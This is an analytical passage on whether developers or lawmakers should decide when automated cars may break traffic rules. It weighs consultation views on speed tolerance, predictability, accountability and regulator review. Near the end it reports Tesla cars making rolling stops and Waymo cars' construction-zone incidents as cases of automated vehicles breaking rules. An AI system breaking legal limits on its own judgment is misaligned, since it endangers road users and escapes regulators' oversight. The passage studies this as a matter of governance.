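Developers have a practical claim to decide when their cars may break a rule, because they see the recordings first and can change the software within days, whereas legislation takes years. If a car may break only the rules on an approved list, it will sometimes make a crash worse by obeying a rule that isn't on the list. Some respondents to the Law Commission's consultation wanted cars to match the speed of surrounding traffic, even slightly above the limit, because a slow car may provoke other drivers into unsafe overtaking. They also saw a case for letting cars slow down gradually when entering a lower limit if braking sharply at the sign might surprise the driver behind.

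Other respondents thought that any tolerance for speeding would become the new limit in practice. They argued that human drivers are given tolerances because older speedometers were inaccurate and people's attention lapses, and that neither reason applies to a computer that measures its speed continuously. They also rejected overtaking as a reason to speed, arguing that a car that needs to exceed the limit to finish overtaking should not have started.

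Predictability is another reason for common rules. Reed and colleagues cite a study in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind, possibly because of where and when they stopped at junctions. If each company chose its own exceptions, other drivers would have to learn how each brand behaves. Letting owners choose would be worse. Reed and colleagues reject a proposal to give each car an "ethical knob" with altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings, partly because one person's selfish setting could kill a pedestrian.

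Their main argument for letting lawmakers decide is accountability. A company has a commercial interest in shorter journeys, and pedestrians cannot vote out its engineers. Developers who spoke to the researchers did not want this power and asked for clear guidance. But legislators also sometimes make bad decisions, or ones that are too vague. Reed and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that nobody had yet provided the ethical goal function they wanted legislators to adopt. The disagreement among the consultation's respondents suggests that it is hard to agree on one.

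The cases support dividing the decision between lawmakers and developers. Lawmakers can decide which purposes justify breaking a rule and set outer limits, for example by allowing a car to mount an empty pavement at walking pace to make way for an ambulance but never to save time. Developers can then work out how the car recognises such a situation, provided that they report each case to a regulator who can see the recording. Tesla's rolling stops would not have had a purpose that justified breaking the rule. Waymo's construction-zone incidents might have had one, since one possible cause was an attempt to avoid other hazards. Only a review of the actual drives could show that the cars had made the wrong choice.
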